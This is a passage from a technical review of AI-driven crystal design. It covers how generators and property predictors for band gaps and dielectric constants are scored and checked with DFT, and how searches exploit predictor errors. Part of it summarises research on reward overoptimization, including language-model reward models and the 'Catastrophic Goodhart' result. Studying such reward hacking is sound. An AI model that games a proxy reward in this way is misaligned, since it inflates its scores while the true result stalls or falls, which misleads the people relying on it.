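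Random test splits are also weak because close relatives of a test crystal are often in the training set. *Benchmarking bandgap prediction in semiconductors under experimental and realistic evaluation settings* (2026) warns that such splits mainly test interpolation and may overstate how well a model generalises. A stricter test holds out every record of a material. Datta (2026) did this in *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* for a related property, the change in refractive index under an electric field. The database had 22 materials, and the model did better than guessing the mean on 9 of the 13 tested.

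In SPARC's solar-cell task, Hsu and colleagues ran DFT on 576 generated crystals with predicted gaps between 0.8 and 1.9 eV and found that 335 of them (58%) were metals or nearly metallic. The predictions for most of the selected crystals were therefore wrong by roughly 0.8 eV or more, at least three times the average test error. Some of the difference between the predicted and DFT gaps may come from the DFT relaxation, which can change a structure after the predictor has scored it.

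### Materials that the predictors cover poorly

**High dielectric constants.** In Lou and Ganose's dataset, the most common electronic dielectric constant is around 3.5, and fewer than 5% of the materials exceed 10. AnisoNet's errors are larger for materials with high dielectric constants. Training on squared error tends to pull predictions for unusual materials towards the average, so AnisoNet probably underestimates high values more often than it overestimates them. A search would then be more likely to miss an exceptional material than to select an ordinary one because its predicted value was too high.

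Predictors can sometimes find exceptional materials despite scarce data, including some beyond the range of their training data. Hua and colleagues screened 13,004 stable compounds with predictors trained on dielectric constants below 100. They found several with band gaps of about 2.4 to 3.4 eV and DFT-calculated dielectric constants between 94 and 195.

**Near-metals.** The electronic part of the dielectric constant rises steeply as the gap closes. An electric field mixes filled electron states with empty ones across the gap, and each pair of states contributes in inverse proportion to the square of the energy between them. *Electronic polarizability as the fundamental variable in the dielectric properties* (2019) adds up these contributions for a simple model with one filled and one empty band:

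ε − 1 ∝ ∫ k² dk / (E + ħ²k²/m)²

Here E is the gap, k is the electron's wavenumber, m is an effective mass and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Substituting k = x√(mE)/ħ moves the gap outside the integral as E^(3/2)/E², or 1/√E. If the bands are much wider than the gap, the remaining integral is nearly constant, so the dielectric constant scales as 1/√E.

An older empirical rule, the Moss relation, has the same form: n⁴E = 95 eV, where n is the refractive index, E is the band gap, and n² is the electronic dielectric constant. By this rule, lowering the gap from 5.0 to 4.9 eV raises the dielectric constant by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 eV raises it by 1.6. The rule is approximate. According to *Material selection for mid-infrared thin-film coatings and windows* (2026), narrow-gap materials such as silicon and germanium lie above it and fluorides lie below it.

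When a band gap is narrow, small differences in it can change the dielectric constant a great deal. Lou and Ganose excluded materials with gaps below 0.5 eV from their screening for this reason. Hsu and colleagues also steered their solar-cell search away from near-metals, partly because their optical predictor is less reliable for such materials.

True metals are a worse problem, because their static dielectric constant is not physically meaningful. A predictor trained on insulators will still return a value, which may look ordinary. The band-gap predictor is then the only safeguard, and because a metal's true gap is zero, almost all its errors are overestimates, which can let metals through.

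The Materials Project contains relaxed crystals, but a generator can produce strained or unrelaxed ones, with stretched bonds or badly placed atoms. Some indirect evidence suggests that this difference matters. *High-order tensor neural network for iteration-free structure relaxation* (2026) found that models predicting energies for catalysts did better when trained on approximately relaxed structures than on unrelaxed ones. It did not make this comparison for band gaps or dielectric constants.

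AnisoNet cannot distinguish between empty spaces wider than its 5 Å cutoff, a limitation Lou and Ganose acknowledge. If the layers of a generated crystal were moved from 6 Å to 12 Å apart, the graph and the prediction would stay the same, but the real dielectric constant would fall because more of the crystal would be vacuum. Relaxing the structure before scoring it, as SPARC does, should catch many such cases if the interatomic potential is accurate.

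**Rare elements.** Lou and Ganose found that AnisoNet gave some materials made only of hydrogen or noble gases a dielectric constant below 1 in at least one direction, which is physically impossible for this kind of response. Their training data lacked these elements, so they excluded such materials. Impossible values are easy to spot, but a prediction of 6 for a material whose true value is 3 would go unnoticed. A generator can easily reach chemistry the predictor wasn't trained on. SPARC's generator can choose from 94 elements, while the Materials Project dataset that Hua and colleagues used covers 72.

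### How errors combine in the figure of merit

Suppose the figure of merit is the gap E multiplied by the dielectric constant ε, and the predictors are wrong by δE and δε. The product is then wrong by

ε·δE + E·δε + δE·δε

The last term is small when both errors are small. The first two terms multiply each error by the other property, so an error in the dielectric constant matters most when the gap is wide, and an error in the gap matters most when the dielectric constant is high.

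The table below applies the average errors of MEGNet (0.314 eV) and AnisoNet (0.297) to six cases. The values for the four named materials are measurements listed in *Universal relation between energy gap and dielectric constant* (2024). The other two cases are illustrations.

| Case | Gap (eV) | Dielectric constant | Product (eV) | Error from the gap (eV) | Error from the dielectric constant (eV) |
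|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium fluoride | 12.6 | 1.96 | 24.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| Wide-gap design | 7 | 2.4 | 16.8 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Diamond | 7.1 | 5.7 | 40.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Gallium arsenide | 1.52 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| High-dielectric design | 3 | 30 | 90 | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| Tin telluride | 0.36 | 40 | 14.4 | 12.6 | 0.1 |

The wide-gap design resembles the fluorides that Cao and Wang's search favoured. For such designs, exploiting the dielectric predictor raises the score more than exploiting the gap predictor, since overestimating the dielectric constant by 1 adds 7 eV, while overestimating the gap by 1 eV adds 2.4 eV. The table may overstate the dielectric error for this design, because AnisoNet's errors are larger at high dielectric constants. Even an error of 6.6%, rather than 0.297, would add 1.1 eV, still more than the 0.75 eV from the gap error.

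Average errors don't settle which predictor a search would exploit near the high-dielectric design. The gap predictor appears to be the better target, because every false electronvolt of gap adds 30 eV, but AnisoNet's average error is a poor guide to the dielectric error here. By the Moss relation, a material with a 3 eV gap has an electronic dielectric constant of only about 5.6, so most of the design's dielectric constant of 30 would have to come from the ions, which AnisoNet does not model. With Hua and colleagues' average error of 1.41, the dielectric error would add 4.2 eV. It would add as much as the gap error if it reached 3.1, or about 10% of the dielectric constant, which is plausible for such an unusual material.

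Metals that the predictor mistakes for insulators are an especially serious problem when candidates are scored by band gap times dielectric constant, because a large predicted constant can multiply the false gap. With a predicted gap of 0.6 eV and a predicted constant of 30, a metal would score 18 eV, slightly more than the best fluoride on Cao and Wang's list. AnisoNet's training data includes no dielectric constants above 15, which limits this risk somewhat. At a predicted constant of 15, a metal would need a false gap of about 1.2 eV to match that fluoride's score.

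The Moss relation also helps explain why the formula itself favours wide gaps when the score uses only the electronic part of the dielectric constant. If the relation held exactly, the product of the gap E and the electronic dielectric constant would equal √(95E), which rises with the gap.

Other reward formulas are sensitive to prediction errors in different ranges. SPARC's dielectric reward is the smaller of two scores, one for the shape of the dielectric tensor and one for the band gap. The gap score rises from 0 at 0.3 eV to 1 at 0.8 eV, so an average error of 0.252 eV within that range changes the score by about 0.5. Above 0.8 eV, overestimating the gap doesn't increase the score further.

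### Errors inherited from the labels

MEGNet and AnisoNet were both trained on PBE calculations, so they inherit the PBE functional's tendency to underestimate band gaps. Cao and Wang add that these calculations leave out spin-orbit coupling (an interaction between an electron's spin and its motion) and the attraction between an excited electron and the hole it leaves behind. Both effects can matter for some materials.

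A low test error does not rule out this bias, because the test labels share it. *Machine Learning Modeling of Temperature-Dependent Optoelectronic Properties of Anharmonic Solid Solutions* (2026) trained one graph network on gaps from PBEsol, a close relative of PBE, and another on gaps from a slower, more accurate type of DFT. The PBEsol gaps were generally narrower, and more of them were below 0.6 eV. Both networks still had average errors below 0.1 eV against their own labels.

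The error varies between materials, so it can change the ranking of candidates. *A data-driven approach for systematic correction of electronic bandgaps* (2026) trained a network to predict the error in DFT gaps, which ranged from about −1.7 to +2.4 eV in its training data. It warns that the network may fail for errors outside this range, which typically occur in wide-gap materials, and for elements missing from the training data. A learned correction can therefore be inaccurate for some of the same materials as the original predictor.

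The labels can also be biased towards some chemical families. The Materials Project applies a correction called +U to transition-metal oxides and fluorides, which usually widens the gap. Hsu and colleagues' band-gap labels include this correction. A search for wide gaps could therefore favour these compounds over sulfides or chlorides of the same metals partly because of the correction.

The PBE bias partly cancels in a product of gap and electronic dielectric constant, because a gap that is too narrow makes the calculated dielectric constant too high. If PBE underestimates a gap by 30% and the dielectric constant follows the inverse square root of the gap, the constant comes out 20% too high and the product only 16% too low. The ionic part of the dielectric constant does not follow the gap in this way, so the bias cancels less in a figure of merit based on the total dielectric constant.

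## How search methods reach the errors, and what anchoring to known crystals prevents

A metal with a falsely wide predicted band gap does harm only if a search proposes it and ranks it highly. This is least likely when ranking a fixed list and more likely with gradient methods. It can be most likely with reinforcement learning, which keeps changing what the generator proposes. The usual KL penalty anchors the generator to its pretrained version, which keeps out implausible crystals but is much less effective against plausible crystals that the predictor overrates.

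### Ranking a fixed list

Ranking a list of candidates can only select prediction errors that are already in the list. Riebesell and colleagues' candidates were all variants of known crystals. Some were metals that the predictor wrongly identified as insulators, but ranking could not add more such metals to the list.

A fixed list also makes the predictor easier to test, because a designer can run DFT on a random sample of the list before ranking it. The sample represents everything the ranking could pick, although it may miss rare errors. A search that creates its own candidates has no fixed population to sample from.

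### Following the predictor's gradient

Training a neural network means calculating how the output error changes with each weight, then adjusting the weights. The same method can calculate how the prediction changes with each part of the input. Gradient inversion holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, so a property predictor can be used to design materials without a separate generator.

Therrien, Sargent and Voznyy (2024), in *Using GNN property predictors as molecule generators*, did this for small molecules. Their graph network takes two tables as input, one with the bond order between each pair of atoms and one with the element of each atom. Unconstrained changes to these numbers would soon produce nonsense, so they built in chemical rules:

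- A rounding function keeps each bond order close to a whole number. It has a slight slope, because the gradient of ordinary rounding is zero almost everywhere.
- The search penalises or blocks changes that would give an atom more than four bonds.
- The number of bonds determines the element. An atom with four bonds is carbon, for example, and one with two bonds is oxygen.
- The search also aims for a composition close to the average of the training data, where the predictor is more reliable.

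The target property was the energy gap between a molecule's highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals, the molecular counterpart of a band gap. The network was trained on about 130,000 molecules with gaps calculated by DFT, and its average test error was about 0.12 eV. Therrien and colleagues generated 100 molecules for each of three target gaps, near the bottom, middle and top of the training range. Each search stopped when the predicted gap was within 0.01 eV of the target.

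DFT calculations on all 300 molecules gave an average prediction error of about 0.8 eV, nearly seven times the test error. The constraints had produced valid molecules, but they couldn't make the predictions correct. Many of the worst errors were for molecules with an oxygen–oxygen bond. One group of these had predicted gaps of around 9.3 eV and DFT gaps of around 8 eV.

The method was still useful. The table shows what share of molecules had a DFT gap within 0.5 eV of the target for this method, for random molecules from the training database, and for a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to molecules and keeps the better ones.

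| Target gap (eV) | Random molecules | Gradient inversion | Genetic algorithm using the predictor | Genetic algorithm using DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 3.4% | 46% | 36% | 12.2% |
| 6.8 | 24% | 50% | 46% | 10.7% |
| 9.3 | 6.0% | 34% | 37% | 5.4% |

The genetic algorithm doesn't use gradients, but with the same predictor its molecules missed the targets by 0.80 to 1.24 eV on average, no better than gradient inversion's 0.81 to 0.83 eV. The gradient therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the errors. Any search that relies on this predictor over a wide enough space will find molecules whose properties the predictor gets wrong. The version in the DFT column, which avoids the predictor, ran 197 to 484 DFT calculations per target and got fewer hits than the predictor version did with 100 molecules.

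This experiment was also a fairly mild test, since the search aimed for a target value and stopped there. A search for the maximum has no such stopping point, and the only prediction errors that improve its score are overestimates.

In a second task, Therrien and colleagues sought designs with logP in a target range. LogP is the solubility measure from the benchmark that Kajino and colleagues criticised. They trained a network to imitate the standard logP formula, which they treated as the ground truth. The network's average test error was only 0.20, but the formula placed just 43.5% of the designs for one range, and 14.4% for another, within their target. The network adds up contributions from individual atoms, and misclassifying a single carbon atom can shift the total by up to 1.36.

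Gradient methods have another weakness. They need inputs that can vary smoothly, but atoms and bonds come in whole numbers. Therrien and colleagues found that small departures from whole numbers could change the prediction significantly, so they added random noise to the inputs during training to make the network less sensitive to such departures. Without a precaution like this, a search can raise the prediction by using fractions of a bond that no real molecule has.

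Recent work on alloys has the same difficulty. In *Differentiable Inverse Design of Short-Range Order in High-Entropy Alloys*, Ding and Tetsassi Feugmo (2026) arrange the atoms in a cobalt–chromium–nickel alloy to reach a target stiffness. During the search, each site holds a mixture of the three elements, and a final step assigns each site a single element. Their stiffness predictor had about 5,000 adjustable parameters and only 38 training examples. Its R² on held-out data was −0.65, worse than always guessing the mean.

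They nevertheless ran the search for four targets and checked the results with an interatomic potential:

| Target stiffness (GPa) | Predicted (GPa) | Calculated with the potential (GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 220 | 207 |
| 240 | 239 | 297 |
| 260 | 259 | 258 |
| 280 | 264 | 264 |

Ding and Tetsassi Feugmo emphasise that three of the four results are within about 6% of the target. This is weak evidence that the design method works, because the targets are close together and the alloy designed for 240 GPa came out stiffer than the one designed for 280 GPa. They attribute the 240 GPa miss to extrapolation by the predictor and recommend about 500 training examples. The search had matched the predicted stiffness to the 240 GPa target almost exactly, so nothing in the search indicated a problem.

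### Guided diffusion

Guided diffusion combines the predictor's gradient with a generator. Zheng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Predicting Equilibrium Distributions for Molecular Systems with Deep Learning*, used it to design carbon crystals with a chosen band gap. Their diffusion model had learned from 15,697 carbon structures. At each denoising step, the direction of movement is the sum of two terms:

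∇ log q(R | c) = ∇ log q(R) + ∇ log q(c | R)

Here R is the structure and c is the requested band gap. The first term comes from the generator and points towards realistic carbon structures. The second comes from a band-gap predictor and points towards structures predicted to have gap c. The first term therefore acts as an anchor, which pure gradient inversion lacks.

The results were chemically sensible, with graphite-like structures for a target gap of 0 eV and diamond-like ones for 4 eV. But Zheng and colleagues also found that small changes to a structure sometimes greatly changed the predicted gap. They take this as a sign that the predictor had overfitted to the stable structures in its training data. Diffusion starts from nearly random atoms, so for much of the process the predictor's gradient is computed on structures unlike any it was trained on.

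With guidance, the generator produced more unphysical structures, such as near-graphite with bond angles that weren't exactly 120°. Almost all the crystals still matched a known structure in the dataset (99.99%, against 99.87% without guidance), but their average deviation from the match rose from 0.16 to 0.22 on a normalised scale. The anchor kept the search among known types of carbon, but the predictor's gradient distorted the structures within those types. Zheng and colleagues suggest training the predictor on noisy structures as well, or adding guidance from an energy model.

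### Training the generator on predicted scores

Guidance leaves the generator itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning retrains it, so a mistake that earns a high score in one round can affect every later round. Cao and Wang maximise

L = E[ r(x) − τ · ln( p_θ(x) / p_base(x) ) ]

where x is a crystal sampled from the fine-tuned generator, r(x) is its predicted score, and p_θ(x) and p_base(x) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and pretrained generators produce it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two generators. The coefficient τ determines how much divergence costs.

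The penalty is a deduction from each crystal's score. Cao and Wang set τ to 2 for the product of band gap and dielectric constant, measured in eV. If the fine-tuned generator produces a crystal ten times as often as the pretrained one did, the deduction is 2 × ln 10, or 4.6 eV. A crystal that the pretrained generator would almost never produce needs an extremely high score to become common.

The best possible generator under this objective has a simple form. Define

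p*(x) = p_base(x) · exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

L = τ · ln Z − τ · KL(p_θ ‖ p*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so L is highest when p_θ equals p*. The ideal fine-tuned generator is the pretrained one with each crystal's probability multiplied by exp(r/τ). The target distribution of guided diffusion has the same form, with log q(c | R) in place of r/τ.

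Cao and Wang point out that this formula can be read as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained generator as the prior and exp(r/τ) as the likelihood. A Bayesian would give less weight to evidence from an unreliable source, but the formula gives a predicted score the same weight whether or not the predictor is reliable for that crystal.

The formula lets us estimate the effect of a particular error. Suppose the pretrained generator sometimes produces a family of crystals with 7 eV gaps, and the predictor overestimates their dielectric constant by 1. Each crystal's score is then 7 eV too high. With τ = 2, the family becomes exp(7/2) ≈ 33 times as common as it would be with correct scores. If it would otherwise make up 1% of the output, it would now make up about 25%.

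### What the penalty does to true value and error

The earlier model of independent normal errors shows what happens across the pretrained generator's whole output. As before, true values have mean μ and standard deviation s, and errors have standard deviation σ. The score is r = v + e, so the multiplier exp(r/τ) splits into exp(v/τ) and exp(e/τ), which act separately. For the true value, completing the square gives

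exp(−(v − μ)²/2s²) · exp(v/τ) ∝ exp(−(v − μ − s²/τ)²/2s²)

In this model, a search with a KL penalty shifts the bell curve of true property values up by s²/τ and the bell curve of errors up by σ²/τ. Halving τ doubles both the true gain and the average error, so error makes up the same share of the predicted gain, σ²/(s² + σ²), at any penalty strength. The KL penalty therefore limits how far the search goes without filtering out error.

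The KL divergence at the optimum is (s² + σ²)/2τ², so the gains grow with its square root. Ranking, which generates N candidates and keeps the best, has a KL divergence of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates. With s = 2 and σ = 1, fine-tuning to the same divergence would give a predicted gain of 7.7, against 7.2 for ranking, and a fifth of the gain would be error in both cases. At equal divergence, fine-tuning is therefore no riskier than ranking in this model, but it can reach much higher divergences. To reach a divergence of 20 by ranking, a designer would have to score more than a billion candidates.

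The fixed proportion breaks down when some materials are much worse predicted than others. Take the earlier mixed pool, in which 1% of candidates have σ = 6 and the rest have σ = 1, as the output of the pretrained generator. The optimum for different values of τ is then:

| τ | Share of badly predicted crystals | True gain | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
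| 2 | 45% | 2.0 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 96% | 2.7 | 23.1 |

Lowering τ from 3 to 1.5 raises the predicted gain from 2.4 to 25.7, but the true gain rises only from 1.3 to 2.7. Most of the change happens within a narrow range of τ, so a setting that worked for one predictor or figure of merit may fail for another. The true gain never falls here because the badly predicted crystals are as good on average as the others. If the badly predicted crystals were mostly metals, the true gain would fall as their share grew.

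The problem is worse when errors have heavier tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, a generator can reach an arbitrarily high predicted reward with almost no KL divergence from the pretrained generator, while its true value stays the same. One such generator matches the pretrained one, except that with a small probability δ it produces a crystal whose error exceeds a large threshold t. If a fraction q of the pretrained generator's crystals have errors that large, the KL divergence is at most δ · ln(1/q).

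Suppose q = 1/t³, a power law. Then the KL divergence per unit of δ grows only with the logarithm of t, while the reward grows with t. With a KL budget of 0.1, a threshold of 100 adds about 1.1 to the average predicted reward, 10,000 adds about 54, and a million adds about 3,600. If errors are independent of true values, the true gain is zero at every threshold. Under this power law, the objective has no optimum, because Z is infinite for any τ.

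No real predictor gives unlimited scores, so the theorem doesn't apply literally to band gaps, but it is still a reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof that fine-tuning has avoided the predictor's errors. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent, loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. The language-model reward predictors they tested appeared to be light-tailed, but the occasional very large band-gap errors on the Matbench benchmark suggest that errors in band-gap prediction may not be.

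The first systematic measurements came from language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the ground truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. As the KL divergence from the original language model grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score roughly followed d(α − βd) when the optimisation picked the best of many samples, and d(α − β ln d) when it used reinforcement learning, where α and β are fitted constants. The normal model predicts the αd term, and the β term measures how far the true score departs from that prediction.

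Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence from the initial policy but did not measurably improve the true score. Its effect resembled that of stopping training early. They cautioned that this result could depend on their settings, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment for crystals with DFT as the ground truth.

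### Plausible crystals that the predictor gets wrong

The penalty measures how unusual a crystal is relative to the pretrained generator's training data, which can be quite different from how unusual it is relative to the predictor's, the quantity that matters for reward hacking. Cao and Wang's generator was trained on about a million crystals from the Alexandria database, all with at most 20 atoms per cell and less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. AnisoNet, the dielectric predictor, was trained on about 5,400. Many crystals that are ordinary for the generator are therefore probably unlike anything in AnisoNet's training data.

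Metals are the clearest example. Large databases of stable compounds contain many metals, so a pretrained generator produces them readily. If the band-gap predictor wrongly predicts an insulator's band gap for a metal, the KL penalty does little to stop the generator from producing it.

The penalty is more useful against crystals that no database contains, such as structures with badly stretched bonds or absurd compositions. Property predictors are unreliable on these crystals too, so the penalty prevents some reward hacking. A stability filter removes many of the same crystals, which makes it hard to tell how much the penalty adds.

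The penalty is also small for a generator that narrows its output. If fine-tuning restricts the generator to 1% of what it produced after pretraining, in the original proportions, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. With τ = 2, this lowers the merit by 9.2 eV. Many of the crystals that Cao and Wang's fine-tuned generator produced were already in its training data, which makes them plausible as crystals but doesn't show that the predictor scored them correctly.

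A stronger anchor also lowered true performance in Kajino and colleagues' experiment. A new material with exceptional properties is likely to be unusual, and the penalty counts against it just as it does against an unusual material whose predicted properties are wrong.

### An anchor that weakens as the score rises

MatInvent and SPARC use a different penalty, partly because their generators are diffusion models. Cao and Wang's generator writes a crystal as a sequence, so multiplying the probabilities of the symbols gives the probability of the whole crystal. A diffusion model can reach the same crystal by countless noisy paths, so their probabilities can't all be added up. Chen and colleagues therefore penalise the KL divergence at each denoising step. They prove that the sum over all steps is at least as large as the divergence between the final crystals. It can be larger because it also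 counts changes of path that leave the final crystals the same.

They then multiply the penalty by a weight that depends on the reward. In a slightly simplified form, each update follows the gradient of

−α · r · Σ log p_θ(step) + β · (λ − r) · Σ KL(step)

where the sums run over the denoising steps, α and β set the strength of the two parts, and λ is a constant slightly above the highest possible reward. The update treats r as a fixed number. The first part makes high-scoring crystals more likely, and the second pulls the generator back towards its pretrained version.

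Hsu and colleagues adopted this for SPARC with λ = 1.1 and rewards between 0 and 1. The weight λ − r is then 1.1 for a crystal that scores 0 and 0.1 for one that scores 1, so the anchor is 11 times weaker for the highest-scoring crystals. SPARC also reduces β during training, from 0.025 to 0.0125 after 150 updates.

Chen and colleagues chose this design because a uniform penalty also holds the generator back from good crystals. They want the generator to be free to leave the pretrained distribution where the reward is high, but to keep its knowledge of realistic crystals elsewhere. Setting λ above the maximum reward keeps the weight positive. A negative weight would reward the generator for moving away from the pretrained distribution. If the predictor were exact, this design would be a sensible way to speed up the search.

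But the weight of the KL term depends on the predicted score, so a crystal that scores 1 because of a prediction error is anchored as weakly as one whose score is accurate. Predictions at the top of a ranking are also the most likely to be too high. Hsu and colleagues warn that optimising the reward alone may "exploit errors in the property surrogates", and they present the KL term as the safeguard, but it provides the least protection against the errors that raise scores the most.

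The same thing happens to the population as a whole. In SPARC's dielectric run, the average weight fell from 0.93 to 0.54 as the mean reward rose, and it would have fallen by the same amount if the entire rise had been prediction error.

A rough calculation suggests that the anchor was weak from the start. If the weight were constant, the update would correspond to Cao and Wang's objective with τ = β(λ − r)/α. With SPARC's α of 1 and initial mean reward of 0.17, τ would be about 0.023. At the optimum, a crystal scoring 1 would then be about two billion times as common as one scoring 0.5, if the pretrained generator produced both equally often. The real generator was far from this optimum, since its mean reward was only 0.56 after 120 rounds. Limited training in small steps probably did more than the penalty to keep it close to known crystals. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that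 a KL penalty behaves much like early stopping.

Some features of these loops limit the damage. SPARC's reward is capped at 1, so once an overestimate reaches the cap, a larger one doesn't increase the reward. Cao and Wang's product has no cap. The generator also uses the same internal weights for all crystals, so the strong anchor on low-scoring crystals indirectly restrains the high-scoring ones.

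MatInvent stores the 100 highest-scoring crystals and reuses 10 of them at random in each round. This makes learning more efficient, but an overrated crystal can stay in the store and influence the generator many times. A diversity filter counteracts this by reducing the reward once a composition has appeared more than three times, cutting it to zero at six, and removing penalised crystals from the store. The filter works well against a single overrated composition but less well against a family of similar ones. For example, Cao and Wang's list of top designs includes seven compounds of the form Cs₂LiXF₆ that differ only in the metal X, and such a filter would count each as new.

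SPARC also chooses each crystal's space group, or symmetry class, before the generator starts, and the KL term does not cover this choice. After every round, SPARC multiplies each group's starting probability by exp(5m), where m is a running average of the group's reward. If one group's average is 0.4 higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities becomes about seven times its starting value. Random errors largely cancel in this average, but a consistent overestimate for one group remains and raises that group's probability.

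Hsu and colleagues mix in 15% of the starting distribution so that no symmetry group drops out of the search. For the dielectric task, they made that distribution nearly uniform across the groups in the training data, because the target property requires particular symmetries and they did not want common groups to dominate. Rare symmetries therefore came up far more often than among known crystals, and the dielectric predictor had probably seen few examples of them.

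## Dielectric materials designed with predictors and checked by DFT

DFT calculations can show whether searches exploit predictor errors in practice. Three generative studies and two screening studies used DFT to check materials that a predictor had helped select. The results range from close agreement between the predictions and DFT to failure of most of the materials checked, and they depend a good deal on which crystals the researchers chose to check.

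### A search that settled on fluorides

Cao and Wang fine-tuned their generator on the product of predicted band gap and predicted electronic dielectric constant. They then generated 1,000 crystals in a single cubic symmetry class and discarded those that Orb, an interatomic potential, predicted to be unstable. They ran DFT on the 50 crystals with the highest predicted products among those that remained.

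Cao and Wang's published list has 26 compounds: 17 fluorides, eight chlorides and an iodide. The DFT gaps range from 3.17 to 7.37 eV, the dielectric constants from 1.96 to 3.62, and the products of the two from 10.8 to 17.5 eV. All but two of the compounds were already in the generator's training data. They see this as a useful form of retrieval, because the training data had no property labels. A designer could probably have found the same compounds by running the two predictors over the database.

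The other 24 crystals are missing because the list includes only compounds that DFT places less than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull. Most of the 24 were presumably less stable in DFT than Orb had predicted. Some may instead be ytterbium compounds, which Cao and Wang left out of the hull calculation because the reference database lacked them. The list contains Cs₂LiTmF₆ and Cs₂LiLuF₆, and ytterbium sits between thulium and lutetium in the periodic table, so the search may well have proposed the ytterbium version too. The six listed compounds with the highest products only narrowly met the cutoff, at 0.08 or 0.09 eV per atom above the hull.

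Cao and Wang write in their results that the predictions "align well with the DFT results", and they treat this as validation of the method. In their discussion, they write about the same scatter plots that the overall trends are consistent but "noticeable discrepancies remain". Both statements can be true, since predictions can follow a trend and still be wrong for individual crystals.

The more important limitation is that the plots for gap and dielectric constant omit every crystal that failed the DFT stability test, so they show the predictors' accuracy only for stable crystals, most of which were already known. Errors could be larger for the 24 omitted crystals, because unstable crystals are probably less like the predictors' training data. Cao and Wang also report no DFT properties for crystals from the pretrained generator, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning improved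 the true product of gap and dielectric constant.

### Why the search chose wide gaps

The highest dielectric constant on the list is only 3.62. Cao and Wang suspect their dielectric predictor, AnisoNet, but the formula alone may explain the result, because the DFT values on their list show the same tendency toward wide gaps.

The Moss relation puts the product of the gap E and the dielectric constant at √(95E). The DFT products on the list are 52% to 69% of that value, with no obvious dependence on the gap, so they rise roughly with the square root of the gap. Cs₂BaPbI₆ has the highest dielectric constant on the list but the narrowest gap, and its product is only 11.5 eV. Cs₂LiLuF₆ has a gap 2.3 times as wide and a product 1.5 times as high. A search that used DFT as its reward would therefore also have ranked the fluorides above the iodide.

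A search for high dielectric constants would have had to find a very unusual crystal to match the best fluoride's product of dielectric constant and band gap. The highest dielectric constant in AnisoNet's training data is 15. By the Moss relation, a material with that constant has a gap of 0.42 eV and a product of 6.3 eV. To match the fluoride, it would need a gap of 1.17 eV, nearly three times as wide. Some materials do exceed the trend. Diamond has a much higher product than any compound on the list, but it belongs to a different symmetry class from the one Cao and Wang sampled.

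The formula is therefore probably the main reason for the wide gaps. Predictor error may also have contributed, since AnisoNet probably underestimates high values, which could have kept exceptional crystals off the list of high predictions. Finding them would require running DFT on crystals that the predictor ranked low.

The predictions may also have agreed with DFT partly because the search ended at dielectric constants of 2 to 3.6. These values are common in AnisoNet's training data, so the predictor should be fairly accurate there. A formula that pushed the search towards rarer values would have been a harder test.

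### A search that relied on a weak dielectric predictor

In MatInvent's insulator task, Chen and colleagues looked for crystals with a band gap above 3.0 eV, a total dielectric constant above 30, and a product of the two above 210 eV. Tetragonal hafnium dioxide, one of the best insulators of this kind made so far, has a product of about 210 eV. Because the ionic part of the total dielectric constant doesn't vary with the band gap, a crystal can in principle have both a wide gap and a high dielectric constant.

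Their reward weighted the product of band gap and dielectric constant at 80% and each factor alone at 10%. Each term stopped rising at 250 eV for the product, 3.5 eV for the band gap and 50 for the dielectric constant. A very wide gap alone could therefore raise the reward less than it did in Cao and Wang's search.

The gap predictor had an average test error of 0.29 eV. The dielectric predictor, trained on a dataset of only 7,227 crystals, had an average error of 8.0 and an R² of 0.40. For a crystal with a gap of 3.5 eV and a dielectric constant of 50, the average gap error changes the product of the two by about 15 eV, while the average dielectric error changes it by 28 eV. Errors in the predicted dielectric constant could therefore raise the product more during the search.

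Chen and colleagues ran 240 rounds, with up to 32 property evaluations in each. In the first 20 rounds, most crystals had either a wide predicted band gap or a high predicted dielectric constant. By the last 20, the crystals had shifted strongly towards high predicted values for both. The researchers then generated more crystals, ranked them by the predicted product of the two properties and ran DFT on 200 of them.

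More than 95% of the 200 crystals had a DFT gap above 3.0 eV, but only about 20% had a dielectric constant above 30. Seventeen crystals (8.5%) met all three targets. Most of the products of gap and dielectric constant exceeded 120 eV, and four exceeded 400 eV. Chen and colleagues suggest that the dielectric predictor's poor accuracy caused the shortfall.

The paper reports the DFT results without the predicted value for each crystal, so the average overestimate is unknown, but it was probably large. A crystal with a band gap of 5 eV needs a dielectric constant of 42 for the product of the two to reach 210 eV. If the predictions for the top-ranked crystals were around 42 and correct on average, many more than a fifth of those crystals should have had dielectric constants above 30 in DFT.

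The selected crystals nevertheless had clearly higher DFT products than crystals from the pretrained generator. It is unclear how much of this difference came from fine-tuning and how much from the final ranking, because ranking the pretrained generator's output by predicted product would also have raised the average.

Chen and colleagues also used the dielectric predictor for a simpler task, generating crystals with a total dielectric constant above 80. The average predicted value moved towards the target in ten repeated runs. They assessed the fine-tuned generator's output with the same predictor instead of DFT, a practice that Kajino and colleagues criticise. Few of the insulator designs exceeded 30 in DFT, so the predicted values in this task are weak evidence that the crystals have such high dielectric constants.

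### A dielectric score that is easy to satisfy

The dielectric task for SPARC had a different aim. Hsu and colleagues wanted crystals that respond equally along two axes, x and y, but differently along the third, z. The reward was the smaller of a gap score and a tensor score, which depends on

q = g · (1 − m), where m = |ε_xx − ε_yy| / (|ε_xx| + |ε_yy|)

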